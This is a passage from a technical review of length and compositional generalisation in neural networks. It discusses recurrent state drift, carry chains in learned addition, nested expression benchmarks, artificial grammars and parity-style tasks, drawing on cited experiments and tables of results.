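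Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, challenged the idea that training length determines how well a model generalises to longer sequences. They also saw perplexity rise past the training length in released Mamba models, but did their main experiments on a simple linear recurrent network. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of past inputs, and training on *T* steps constrains only the weights on the last *T* inputs. For example, training on two steps might fix the weights on the two most recent inputs at 1 and 0.5. For earlier inputs, one network's weights might continue 0.25, 0.125 and so on, while another's might continue 1, 2, 4 and keep doubling. Both networks fit the training data equally well, but the second becomes useless on long sequences.

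Kamber and Parhi proved that if the state is large enough to store the whole training sequence, networks that fit the data perfectly can differ arbitrarily beyond the training length. They trained networks with 128 units on 4, 8 or 16 steps, using the same data and initial weights but different learning rates, and tested them on sequences of 10,000 steps. Runs with learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 came close to the best possible predictor. Every run with a learning rate high enough to bring training close to instability failed on long sequences, and among these runs, those with higher rates performed worse.

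All these networks trained on equally short sequences, so missing long-sequence states made failure possible but not inevitable, just as training below a length threshold does. But unlike this linear network, real language models have states too small to store everything they read.

Another recent result is harder to fit into the hypothesis. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that longer training also hurts transformers, which have no recurrent state. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on sequences of 2,000 tokens. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, its performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without the penalty, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, but scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, still fell to almost half their maximum by the end of training.

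As a remedy, Vasylenko and colleagues propose applying dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, just before each linear layer. They continued training SmolLM3, a transformer with three billion parameters, on 4,000-token pieces. Without dropout, the model could not find a planted fact in a text of 8,000 tokens, but with dropout it succeeded every time at up to 256,000. Dropout helped less on RULER, where it raised the score at 32,000 tokens from 0 to 25.5 but lowered the score at the training length from 83.5 to 74.1.

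The best version of dropout also helped Mamba-2 on the copying task, raising symbol accuracy at length 300 from 43% to 58%. This gain is of roughly the same order as that from state passing, though the two baselines differ too much for a close comparison. Starting from later states is therefore not the only way to improve performance on long sequences. But dropout may also widen the range of states, since it adds noise to the values from which the model computes them, so this result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

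### A drifting state is not a missing composition

None of these language-model experiments tests whether short sequences leave rare compositions unseen. A symbolic state, such as "three brackets open", can be familiar while the vector that represents it is not. D_6 has the same eight symbolic states in a string of 500 symbols as in one of 40, but a recurrent network's vector for three open brackets may be different after 400 symbols than after 20. Conversely, a short string may require an unfamiliar combination of pieces before the vectors have drifted. Perplexity on ordinary text cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not identify which combinations a prediction depended on.

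Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, almost completely removed the problem of unseen symbolic transitions. One of their tasks tracked rearrangements of only three objects, and sequences of two symbols cover all 36 of its transitions. They trained networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000.

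Many modern recurrent models, including Mamba, are *affine*, meaning that for a given input, the new state is a matrix *A* times the old state, plus a vector *b*. Chung and colleagues proved that such models cannot correct certain errors. Swapping the same two objects twice restores their original order, so an exact model must map the vector for each order back to itself after two swaps. If *A* and *b* now describe both swaps combined, and *c* and *d* are the vectors for two orders, then *Ac* + *b* = *c* and *Ad* + *b* = *d*. Subtracting gives *A*(*c* − *d*) = *c* − *d*, so the two swaps do not change any error in the direction from one of these vectors to the other.

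Small errors of this kind can add up. If two orders are one unit apart, and each pair of swaps adds an error of 0.002 in the same direction, the state is halfway to the wrong order after 250 pairs. Chung and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of each order's vectors to the distance between orders. The point at which this ratio passed one half predicted how long the affine models stayed accurate.

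In the task with three objects, three of the eleven affine models did not learn to track the order even at the training lengths. Seven stayed at least 90% accurate up to lengths between 60 and 400 symbols, and the two-layer version of the other reached 1,000. These figures are for the best settings in a search, so typical runs may be worse. The two networks whose updates also depended on the current state, which let them correct errors, reached 1,000. The affine models that learned the task but lost track on longer sequences had seen every transition many times in training, so missing transitions cannot explain their failures. Drift might also have contributed to the plain recurrent network's poor run on D_12.

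## Addition with long carry chains

The affine networks in the last section made errors on long sequences even though the short ones contained every transition. Addition allows a more direct test of coverage, because an experimenter can vary how often long carry chains appear without changing the length of the numbers.

### The order of the answer

A transformer doing addition usually writes its answer one digit at a time, using the same number of layers for each digit. The order in which it writes the digits therefore determines how much of a carry chain it must resolve within those layers.

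In reverse order, with the last digit first, each step needs only one pair of digits and the carry into it. These are the 200 transitions counted earlier, all common in short sums. The network doesn't have to store the carry. Hattie Zhou and colleagues wrote a program for reverse addition in RASP-L, a relative of C-RASP in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Their program works out the carry from the previous pair and the digit just written. If the previous pair sums to 10 or more, there is a carry. If it sums to 9 and the digit just written is 0, a carry must have arrived and passed through. Otherwise there is no carry.

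In the usual forward order, even the first digit of a sum can depend on the units, as the leading 1 in 381 + 619 = 1000 does. Zhou and colleagues' forward program numbers, from left to right, the digit pairs that do not sum to 9, and sends each new carry to the pair with the next lower number. It can do this without following the chain step by step because every pair between the two sums to 9 and passes the carry on. With a zero in front of each number, the pairs in 381 + 619 sum to 0, 9, 9 and 10. The 0 gets number 1 and the 10 gets number 2, so the carry from the units lands on the leading zero and turns it into 1. The rest of the chain is easy, because each digit already written shows that a carry came through.

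This program works for a carry chain of any length, but it is much longer than the one for reverse order. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. If so, a network trained on random sums in forward order may learn the shortcut of looking only a few digits ahead.

### Ordinary sums and hard sums

Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer transformers in both orders and tested them on sums of 50-digit numbers, with 20 runs at each training length. They inserted *index hints*, letters that mark each digit's place, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. Without the hints, the networks did no better than chance on sums five or more symbols longer than those in training.

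Both forward-order and reverse-order networks generalised well in the ordinary test, which used random numbers. In the hard test, every sum had the longest possible carry chain. Most reverse-order networks solved these sums perfectly once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, but the forward-order networks did not generalise at all.

Long chains were equally scarce in both training sets. Each run took 30,000 steps, with 64 blocks of text per step. With training numbers of up to 40 digits, a block held about three sums, so a run included nearly 6 million. The longest chain among them probably covered eight positions, compared with 50 in the hard test. If the lack of long chains were enough to cause failure, the reverse-order networks should have failed too.

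When Zhou and colleagues then trained with balanced carry sampling, which makes long carry chains common, the forward-order networks also generalised well to the hard sums. The maximum training length had not changed, so longer training strings cannot explain the improvement. Of the experiments on addition, this one most directly supports the claim that rare compositions limit length generalisation.

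The networks that passed the hard test after training on numbers of up to 40 digits had extrapolated, because those numbers cannot contain a chain of 50 positions. The result therefore doesn't show that the network had to see each case it would meet. A more plausible explanation is that frequent chains of 10, 20 or 30 positions penalised every rule that looks a short, fixed distance ahead. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute the gain to training data that shortcut programs no longer fit. However, balanced sampling also makes digit pairs that sum to 9 more common. They are about half of the pairs under the first number, compared with a tenth in random sums, so the networks got more practice with such pairs as well as with long chains.

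An earlier attempt at the same remedy was less successful. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied a network that repeatedly applies one small update to all positions at once. Their networks typically failed on carries of more than about 20 places, but random tests almost never reveal such failures because a carry in a random binary sum travels *k* places with probability 2^−*k*. When they included 20-digit sums with long carries in the training data, the networks usually got carries of 20 places right but not carries of 30.

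That seems to support the strong version of the claim, since 20-digit sums cannot contain a chain of 30. But the hard test for the transformers used sums only 25% longer than the training length of 40, while the one for Price and colleagues' networks used sums 50% longer than the training length. The architectures also differ, and Price and colleagues found that some random seeds gave networks that generalised better. Together, the two experiments show that common long chains can help, but not how far beyond the longest of those chains a network will extrapolate.

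### Random tests contain few long chains

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that carries are not a major obstacle. They trained transformers on 30 million random sums of numbers with 1 to 40 digits, written in reverse order with index hints. The best of their ten runs scored above 98% on 100-digit sums. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, and the researchers concluded that special sampling of carries might be unnecessary.

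If carries made no difference, we would expect an even split, because the probability *c* that a carry arrives at a position far from the right-hand end satisfies *c* = 0.45 + 0.1*c*, which gives one half. The analysis is therefore good evidence that an ordinary carry is no harder than no carry. But it provides little evidence about long chains, because Yongchao Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 sums at each length, and the longest chain among 1,000 random 100-digit sums probably covers five positions. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' networks also did well on random sums, including the networks that failed the hard test.

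In forward order, even the networks with the best position encoding declined beyond 60 digits. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues suggest that carrying across longer numbers exceeded the network's capacity. Rare chains can account for only a small decline. Chains of four or more positions occur in about 4% of random 100-digit sums, only 1.7 times as often as in 60-digit sums, so a network that could handle all shorter chains would lose at most about four percentage points of accuracy.

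### Twenty carries after training on seven

Lee and colleagues tested carry chains separately from the length of the numbers. They first trained a transformer on correct sums of up to 10 digits. In each later round, the network added numbers one digit longer, and the researchers trained it further on its own answers. This extended the training data to 19 digits without any more correct answers from outside. The network had no position labels or index hints.

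Lee and colleagues then built a test set with at least 500 sums for each maximum chain length, up to 20. The reverse-order network stayed nearly perfect at every chain length, while the forward-order network fell to 80% accuracy on chains of 20. The test sums were at most about one digit longer than the training sums, so unfamiliar length can explain little of the difference.

The roughly 2.5 million training sums probably contained about three carry chains of seven or more positions and none of eight or more. This estimate assumes that Lee and colleagues' "cascading carries" are carry chains in the strict sense used here. Runs of carries in which some digit pairs start a new carry are much more common, so under a looser definition the training data would have contained more long chains.

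On the stricter reading, the 80% is remarkable, because a network that looked only seven or eight digits ahead would get nearly all the sums with 20-position chains wrong. The forward-order network must have learned something more general, though not reliably. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' forward-order networks failed completely, but they were tested on much longer chains in longer numbers, and were trained without a gradual series of lengths.

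Ordinary accuracy again made the results look better. After 60 rounds of the same procedure, with a filter to remove answers that were too short, Lee and colleagues' forward-order network still scored above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

| Experiment | Order of the answer | Long chains in training | Hard test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hattie Zhou and colleagues | last digit first | very rare | chains of 50 | most runs perfect above a training length of 40 |
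| Hattie Zhou and colleagues | first digit first | very rare | chains of 50 | no generalisation |
| Hattie Zhou and colleagues | first digit first | common | chains of 50 | strong generalisation |
| Lee and colleagues | last digit first | very rare | chains of 20 | nearly perfect |
| Lee and colleagues | first digit first | very rare | chains of 20 | 80% |

These results are compatible because what counts as a single case for the network depends on digit order. In forward order, the leftmost digit of a carry chain depends on the whole chain, and the network has to compute it in one pass, so a chain of 20 positions is its own rare case. In reverse order, the same chain is 20 separate steps, each of which occurs thousands of times in short sums. The scarcity of long chains hurts generalisation when a network must treat the chain as one unit, though even then some networks partly compensate.

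### Longer numbers without new carries

Networks must train on numbers much longer than two digits to learn reverse-order addition, although two-digit numbers should be enough if the task needs only 200 transitions. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues varied the maximum training length, and gave the networks more examples when the numbers were shorter.

| Longest training numbers | Training sums | Generalised up to |
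|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits |

All 200 transitions occurred more than a million times in the 10-digit data, yet these networks did not generalise at all, so unseen carries cannot be the reason. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues believe the harder part of addition is finding the right digits to add. They examined the network's errors on 11-digit sums after training on 10 digits and found that it had often added digits next to the correct ones.

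Ten networks trained on the same data in the same order, but with different initial weights, all reached nearly zero training loss, yet their accuracy on long sums varied widely. Changing only the order of the training data also had a large effect. After the researchers excluded two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers on 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. These errors were spread fairly evenly over the positions, which suggests occasional mistakes more than a missing rule.

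Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, supplied the missing practice without any long sums. They trained transformers on reverse addition of numbers with up to 16 digits, and on two related tasks using numbers with up to 32 digits. In the *no-carry* task, the network adds each pair of digits and ignores carries. In the *carry-only* task, it marks the positions that receive a carry. For 381 + 619, written in reverse as 183 + 916, the no-carry answer is 0990 and the carry-only answer is 0111. Adding these digit by digit and dropping any carry gives 0001, which is 1000 in reverse.

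Networks that trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. When networks also trained on the two longer tasks, some runs learned to add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had never seen a sum that long. This result varied across five sets of initial weights. Within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits swung up and down during training, while accuracy on shorter sums stayed high. Accuracy remained low beyond 32 digits.

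Cai and colleagues also tested whether long inputs alone would help by replacing the related tasks with one in which the network copies the first of two long numbers. The benefit disappeared, so the long task has to require a similar computation, not just attention to high positions. Transfer was strongest when the training lengths of the two kinds of task differed by no more than a factor of two.

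The comparison between the two related tasks is the most informative for the coverage explanation. Training on both together helped long addition most, but the no-carry task alone, which used long numbers without any carries, helped more than the carry-only task alone. This fits Yongchao Zhou and colleagues' view that matching up the digits is the main difficulty, but it does not fit the idea that the 16-digit sums lacked some combination of carries. The carry-only task also used random digits, so it contained few long carry chains.

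Cai and colleagues also tracked the networks' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other positions, during training. For related arithmetic tasks, the gap in accuracy between the short task and the long one narrowed as the two tasks came to rely on the same heads. They found no such link for addition and copying. This correlation does not establish that sharing heads causes the transfer, but it suggests that the network applies what it learned on long inputs to the addition task.

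### When the short sums are the rare ones

An older experiment shows that the distribution of lengths can matter even when the training data contains all the carries. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned a T5 language model with 220 million parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 60 digits. When they drew each length equally often, the model scored 100% on test sums of every length. When they drew the numbers uniformly, so that 90% had the full 60 digits, it scored 100% on a test set with the same skew but 1.4% on one with balanced lengths.

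In the balanced test, one sum in 59 (1.7%) had 60-digit numbers, so the model scored about as well as if it could add only those. The skewed training set should have contained about 810 sums of two 59-digit numbers, about eight of two 58-digit numbers and probably none of two shorter numbers. Yet each of the 200 transitions occurred in it about 30,000 times. The model therefore had ample practice with carries but failed on shorter numbers, which were almost absent from its training.

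Nogueira and colleagues also found a case where reverse order lost its advantage. They trained T5 models on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on random 60-digit sums. The 220-million-parameter model scored 86% in forward order and 0% in reverse, and a three-billion-parameter model scored 99% in forward order and 97% in reverse.

Nogueira and colleagues had their models write a place value after each digit, so that 832 became 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0. They suspect that this helped in forward order because the model had to commit to the full length of the answer at the start, whereas in reverse order it could stop at the longest length it had seen. Random 60-digit sums contain few long carry chains, so the test rarely exercised the main advantage of reverse order. Which order works better therefore depends on whether long carry chains or long answers make the test hard.

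### Three-digit sums with every step shown

All of these networks were trained only on sums and their answers. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, instead trained a small recurrent model on complete records of a simple machine doing addition. At each step, the machine reads one cell of a grid, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. The model learned to predict each symbol and move from the current cell and its own internal state.

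Papazov and colleagues trained on 225 decimal sums of numbers with at most three digits. They found no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which their hardware ran out of memory. The longest training record had 70 steps, whereas a sum of 2,450-digit numbers took about 12 million.

Their tests included few long carry chains. At each length, they used ten random sums and the 100 sums of numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 777 + 555. In a repeated-digit sum, either every pair of digits produces a carry on its own or none does. The perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that the model can add longer numbers than that it can handle long carry chains, although a model that adds one position at a time has no obvious reason to find chains difficult.

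The training set did not contain all 200 transitions. Of the possible digit pairs, 55 sum to 9 or less, and such a pair could receive a carry only in the 25 randomly chosen sums. Those sums have at most 50 positions where a carry can arrive, so at least five of the 55 pairs never appeared with a carry. The missing cases may not matter, because the model reads the two digits one after the other. If it adds the carry to the first digit before it reads the second, then 3 with a carry becomes the same case as 4 without one.

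## Nested expressions, artificial grammars and a few long training examples

Addition has no nesting, so a longer sum is wider but no deeper. With nested expressions, an experimenter can vary length and depth independently. Nested expressions are also closer to language, where phrases contain other phrases.

### Nested lists of unfamiliar depth

ListOps is a benchmark of nested lists of digits. Each list starts with an operation (largest, smallest, median or sum modulo 10) followed by digits or further lists. In MAX(3, MIN(7, 5), 2), the inner list gives 5, so the answer is 5.

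Pert and colleagues trained several networks on expressions of 5 to 40 symbols, nested at most three deep, with at most nine arguments per list. They tested each combination of length range, depth limit and argument limit on 10,000 expressions. The table gives average accuracy after training on a million expressions, with at most nine arguments per list.

| Network | 21–40 symbols, depth up to 3 | 21–40 symbols, depth up to 5 | 61–80 symbols, depth up to 3 | 61–80 symbols, depth up to 5 |
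|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level tree | 94.3% | 45.5% | 79.2% | 37.3% |
| Balanced tree with a different merging rule | 88.0% | 46.5% | 72.5% | 39.7% |
| Pert and colleagues' tree network | 81.9% | 42.8% | 67.8% | 37.3% |
| Transformer that favours nearby symbols | 85.1% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 33.0% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 43.8% | 50.0% | 37.2% |

The two best networks lost 49 and 42 percentage points between the first two columns of results. Unfamiliar length cannot explain this fall, because expressions of 21 to 40 symbols are within the training lengths. Extra rounds of merging are not the reason either, since the number of rounds depends only on length. On expressions of 61 to 80 symbols at familiar depths, each of these networks lost only about 15 points. Wider lists also lowered scores much less. With up to 14 arguments and familiar depths, the balanced tree still scored 86.9% on expressions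 of 21 to 40 symbols.

The harder test also includes some shallow expressions, because its depth limit is only a maximum. If the two-level tree does as well on those as in the easier test, and gets one in ten of the deeper ones right by guessing a digit, deeper expressions would have to make up 58% of the test to account for its score. If they make up more, the tree gets a larger share of them right, up to 45.5%. It can get some of these right without understanding the nesting, because the largest item in a list that contains a 9 is 9, whatever its inner lists evaluate to.

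More training data of the same kind did not help the network handle deeper nesting. When the training set grew from 100,000 expressions to a million, the two-level tree's accuracy on 21 to 40 symbols rose from 65.1% to 94.3% at familiar depths, but only from 45.2% to 45.5% under the higher depth limit. Since the network improved on shallow expressions, its accuracy on the deeper ones probably fell. This is what the strong version of the claim predicts.

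Penalising departures from associativity during training did not fill the gap either. In Pert and colleagues' own network, the penalty raised accuracy on 21 to 40 symbols from 72.6% to 81.1% at familiar depths, but only from 42.4% to 42.7% with the higher depth limit. The gain at familiar depths was also erratic, as penalty strengths of 0.25, 1 and 5 helped while 0.5 and 2 made almost no difference.

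These results are good evidence that networks often fail to work out compositions missing from their training data, but not that short expressions have to lack those compositions, because Pert and colleagues set the depth limit themselves. A list of two digits takes four symbols (the operation with its opening bracket, the digits and the closing bracket), and each further level adds at least three, so thirteen levels fit into 40 symbols. Deeper expressions of the same length also tend to contain more lists, with fewer arguments in each, so the two tests differ in more than depth.

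### Depth and length in other nested tasks

Zhiyuan He (2025), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained GPT-2, an early transformer language model, on Boolean expressions with at most five operators and tested it on expressions with up to 14. Accuracy fell steeply with depth among expressions of equal length (average correlation −0.92), but was only weakly correlated with length among expressions of equal depth (average −0.21). The paper concludes that depth is much harder for transformers than length.

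The individual accuracies are less one-sided. At depth four, which five operators can reach, the model got 100% right with five operators, 86% with six and 70% with seven. Guessing would get about 50%. The published correlations start at six operators, so they leave out the drop from 100% to 86%. Including it changes the correlation at depth four from −0.31 to −0.60. Any expression nested more than five deep also has more than five operators, so unlike the networks in ListOps, the model was never tested on an unfamiliar depth at a familiar length.

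Zhiyuan He attributes the failures to the fixed number of layers, reasoning that each layer can resolve one level of nesting. But models with four to eight layers differed by no more than one percentage point at any depth up to ten. If too few layers had caused the failures, the larger models should have handled deeper expressions than the smaller ones. The result fits a gap in the training data better, since all the models had the same gap.

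In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a small transformer trained on expressions nested at most one level deep was right on every flat expression of 1,000 symbols but always wrong on ((id)), which has five symbols. Adding deeper expressions to the training data let it handle pure nesting up to depth seven, but it then lost its ability to handle long inputs. The same trade-off appeared in a second kind of network.

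Whether a long or deep problem is unfamiliar also depends on how a model divides it, just as it depends on digit order in addition. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares a model that writes out its whole calculation as one chain of reasoning with a recursive model that handles each nested call as a separate, smaller problem. Both were nearly perfect below the training limits. Beyond them, the single-chain model's accuracy fell sharply with length and steadily with depth. The recursive model stayed accurate on deeper problems and on longer ones, except in the longest range, where some of the smaller problems were themselves longer than any in training.

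### Artificial grammars

Before large language models became common, researchers tested similar abilities on artificial languages. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, built a translation task in which the input describes a series of edits to a string and the output is the edited string. The input "echo reverse A B C" becomes C B A A, because "reverse" turns the string around and "echo" repeats its last symbol. They generated about 100,000 input-output pairs and tuned the grammar so that the joint distribution of lengths and depths matched that of a corpus of English sentences. On test data from the same distribution, a transformer got 92% of the outputs completely right, a convolutional network 85% and an LSTM 79%.

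Their *productivity* test measures length generalisation. Matching the data to English makes such a test more realistic, but it also makes failures on long inputs harder to explain, because longer inputs tend to contain more edits and deeper nesting, and very long ones are scarce. Hupkes and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on nested arithmetic, in which gated recurrent networks handled expressions longer and deeper than those in training, though accuracy fell quickly as the expressions grew.

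A more recent experiment held the training length fixed and varied the grammar. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) created 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order. For each language, they trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words. They tested the networks on sentences of up to 20 words and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) by the order of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O).

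| Order | Share of the world's languages | LSTM, 3–8 words | LSTM, 11–20 words | Recurrent, 3–8 words | Recurrent, 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 54% | 38.7 | 131.9 | 40.4 | 91.8 |
| SVO | 23% | 38.7 | 160.7 | 40.6 | 93.2 |
| VSO | 12% | 39.1 | 180.9 | 40.1 | 109.0 |
| VOS | 5% | 38.5 | 207.5 | 39.7 | 114.2 |
| OSV | 4% | 38.8 | 141.5 | 41.0 | 94.6 |
| OVS | 1% | 38.4 | 205.5 | 39.7 | 118.0 |

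Word order made almost no difference at the training lengths. On the longer sentences, both networks did best with the three orders that put the subject before the verb. El-Naggar and colleagues emphasise that the networks coped better with word orders common among the world's languages. On the longest sentences, the correlation between commonness and perplexity was −0.43 for the recurrent network and −0.33 for the LSTM. For the transformer, it was significant only at the training lengths. But OSV is rare and did nearly as well as SOV, so subject position describes these averages at least as well as commonness does.

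The training sentences had the same lengths and vocabulary in every language, so length and vocabulary alone cannot explain why perplexity on long sentences differed so much between word orders. The networks' biases probably matter, but El-Naggar and colleagues did not count the combinations in each language's short sentences, so coverage may have differed too. Some of the rise in perplexity may also occur because a network that has never seen a ninth word has learned to expect the sentence to end by then.

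The long sentences in this experiment were also not necessarily deeply nested, since the researchers made them by joining or inserting shorter ones, often with a conjunction. To test nesting, they wrote 500 sentences per language with one relative clause inside another. This structure takes more than eight words, so it never occurred in training. On these sentences, a word order's commonness did not correlate significantly with perplexity in any of the three networks. When the relative clause instead contained a clause such as "John said that", the correlation was significant for the transformer (−0.24) and the recurrent network (−0.18), but not for the LSTM. The word orders that help with longer sentences therefore do not reliably help with more deeply nested ones.

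### Replacing a few short examples with long ones

A few long examples might supply a missing case when more short ones cannot. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on step-by-step solutions to 18 tasks, including addition, sorting and finding shortest paths. Computer programs generated the solutions in the style of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works in very small steps. Each step copies out the values it needs and then performs one simple operation.

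Each task had a short, a medium and a long range, such as 10 to 30, 31 to 40 and 41 to 50 digits for addition, or graphs of 3 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20 points for shortest paths. After training on the short range alone, the model scored between 62% and 93% in the long range on one representative task from each of eight kinds of algorithm, compared with 3% to 39% before this training.

For the tasks that still had room to improve, Hua and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and changed the mixture.

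| Short examples | Medium examples | Long examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% |

On almost all of these tasks, accuracy on long problems rose quickly up to the 80:10:10 mixture, after which further long examples added little. Judging by the eight representative tasks, accuracy could still have risen by 7 to 38 percentage points. The result fits Henry and colleagues' theory, in which one long string can be worth many short ones.

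A tenth of a 100,000-example training set is still 10,000 long problems. Long sums have more digits, so in addition that tenth supplies about 19% of the digits. The test also no longer measures length generalisation once the training set includes the long range. As with the longer bracket strings, the gain could come from better coverage or from practice on long problems.

The form of the solutions mattered as much as their length. On the representative recursion task, a model trained only on short problems scored 87.0% in the long range when the solutions laid out every step in one ordered sequence, and 30.8% when they did not. The training problems were equally long in both cases. With small, uniform steps, a long problem probably repeats familiar cases.

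### Frequency in large language models

Large language models usually train on sequences of thousands of tokens, which are long enough to hold most nested expressions that people write. If such a model has never seen a particular composition, this is more likely because people seldom write it than because the training sequences were too short.

Deeper nesting can still cause failures in these models when length stays the same. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt lists short Python functions that each add 1, 2 or 3, and asks for the value of a chain of nested calls. Comment lines keep every list at 26 lines, whatever the depth of the chain. Eight models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families got between 1% and 15% of the answers right when they had to resolve a chain of eight calls at once, and between 43% and 99% when they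 resolved one level at a time. In a much smaller test, *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that a language model solved five out of five shallow arithmetic problems but only two out of five deep ones, although the shallow ones had more terms.

Neither test can show that the models failed because deep chains were rare in their training text, since nobody counted the chains. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) notes that such counts are scarce because most developers do not publish their training text and counting through all of it takes substantial resources.

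The OLMo models are an exception, because their training data is public. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and one of its foods, occur together in that data. The more often they did, the better a simple linear rule described how the model gets from one to the other, with a correlation of 0.82. But a model could be accurate even on rare pairs. The largest OLMo model tested named star constellations correctly 84% of the time, although the paired names occurred together only about 21 times on average.

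*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on images of objects that it had seen separately in training but never together. How often the individual objects had occurred in training predicted how well CLIP did. This suggests that a model can sometimes handle an unseen combination if its parts are common enough.

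*Adversarial Concept Search* found a weaker effect. On SCAN, the benchmark of simple commands, the frequency of a command's concepts and how often they occurred together were at most weakly associated with whether a model got the command right. A measure of how each model arranged the concepts in its internal vectors predicted errors better. The same measure predicted errors less well when taken from another model trained on the same examples, so the training data alone did not determine which commands a model would get wrong.

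These three studies examine frequency. None compares models trained on shorter and longer sequences or counts how deeply expressions nest in the training text. They make it plausible that rarity limits what large models learn, but they do not test whether short training sequences are the cause.

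## Failure with full coverage and success with thin coverage

Researchers can rarely check which compositions a large language model's training text contained. They can check easily for some toy tasks, because strings of two to eight symbols already contain every composition. If a network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols still fails such a task on longer strings, unseen compositions cannot be the reason.

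### Parity, cycles and prefixes

The *parity* task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Its automaton has two states, even and odd, and every substring either swaps them or leaves them unchanged. Substrings therefore fall into two equivalence classes, and the four compositions of these classes all occur in the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Pert and colleagues included parity in their 21-task comparison, with the same training lengths (1 to 40) and test lengths (41 to 500) as for the bracket languages. In *cycle navigation*, another of the tasks, the input is a series of moves around a ring of five positions (one step forward, one step back or no step), and the answer is the final position. It has five classes and 25 compositions, and strings of four symbols are long enough to show them all. Pert and colleagues also designed six *prefix languages*, in which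 the answer depends only on the first one, two or four symbols. A piece at least as long as the prefix acts exactly like its first few symbols, so eight symbols are enough to show every composition in all six.

| Task | Every composition fits into | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer that favours nearby symbols | Transformer with randomised positions | Tree network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
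| Parity | 2 symbols | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 100.0% |
| Cycle navigation | 4 symbols | 100.0% | 60.3% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 100.0% |
| Prefix of 1, two letters | 2 symbols | 82.2% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% |
| Prefix of 2, two letters | 4 symbols | 65.4% | 100.0% | 93.0% | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Prefix of 4, two letters | 8 symbols | 99.4% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 58.5% | 100.0% |
| Prefix of 1, four letters | 2 symbols | 61.4% | 100.0% | 40.3% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
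| Prefix of 2, four letters | 4 symbols | 96.9% | 100.0% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
| Prefix of 4, four letters | 8 symbols | 85.0% | 97.3% | 21.3% | 58.2% | 100.0% |

The two transformers did no better than guessing on parity and only slightly better than guessing on cycle navigation, where a random answer is right 20% of the time. The plain recurrent network was perfect on both after the same training, but it did badly on several prefix languages, where it must keep one fact unchanged through hundreds of updates. With a one-symbol prefix and a four-letter alphabet, the automaton has 20 transitions, all of which occur in two-symbol strings, yet the network scored 61.4%.

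The LSTM solved nearly all the prefix languages but scored 60.3% on cycle navigation. It may have counted net steps without wrapping round at five. The net displacement is typically about 5 after 40 random moves and about 18 after 500, so such a count would soon exceed its training range.

Changing only the tree network's merging rule had equally large effects. In the even pairs task, the answer depends on whether the first and last symbols match. The tree scored 51.9% when it merged by plain addition, which loses the order of the two pieces, and 100% with each of four other rules. All five rules scored 100% on parity and cycle navigation, where order doesn't matter.

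The parity result has a weakness as evidence about length, because Pert and colleagues' transformers may never have learned parity even at the training lengths. They had only final answers to learn from, and their strings had up to 40 symbols. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained a six-layer transformer on sums modulo *m*, of which parity is the case *m* = 2. When they gave it only the final answers, it learned parity for strings of up to ten symbols but not for strings of up to 20, even with the largest training set they tried.

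Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran a version that avoids this problem. When the transformer had to write out the running totals, it learned parity for strings of up to 20 symbols from as few as 744 examples. But even after training on the largest available set, which contained all four compositions, it performed at chance on strings of 40 symbols.

### Counting programs and 125 regular languages

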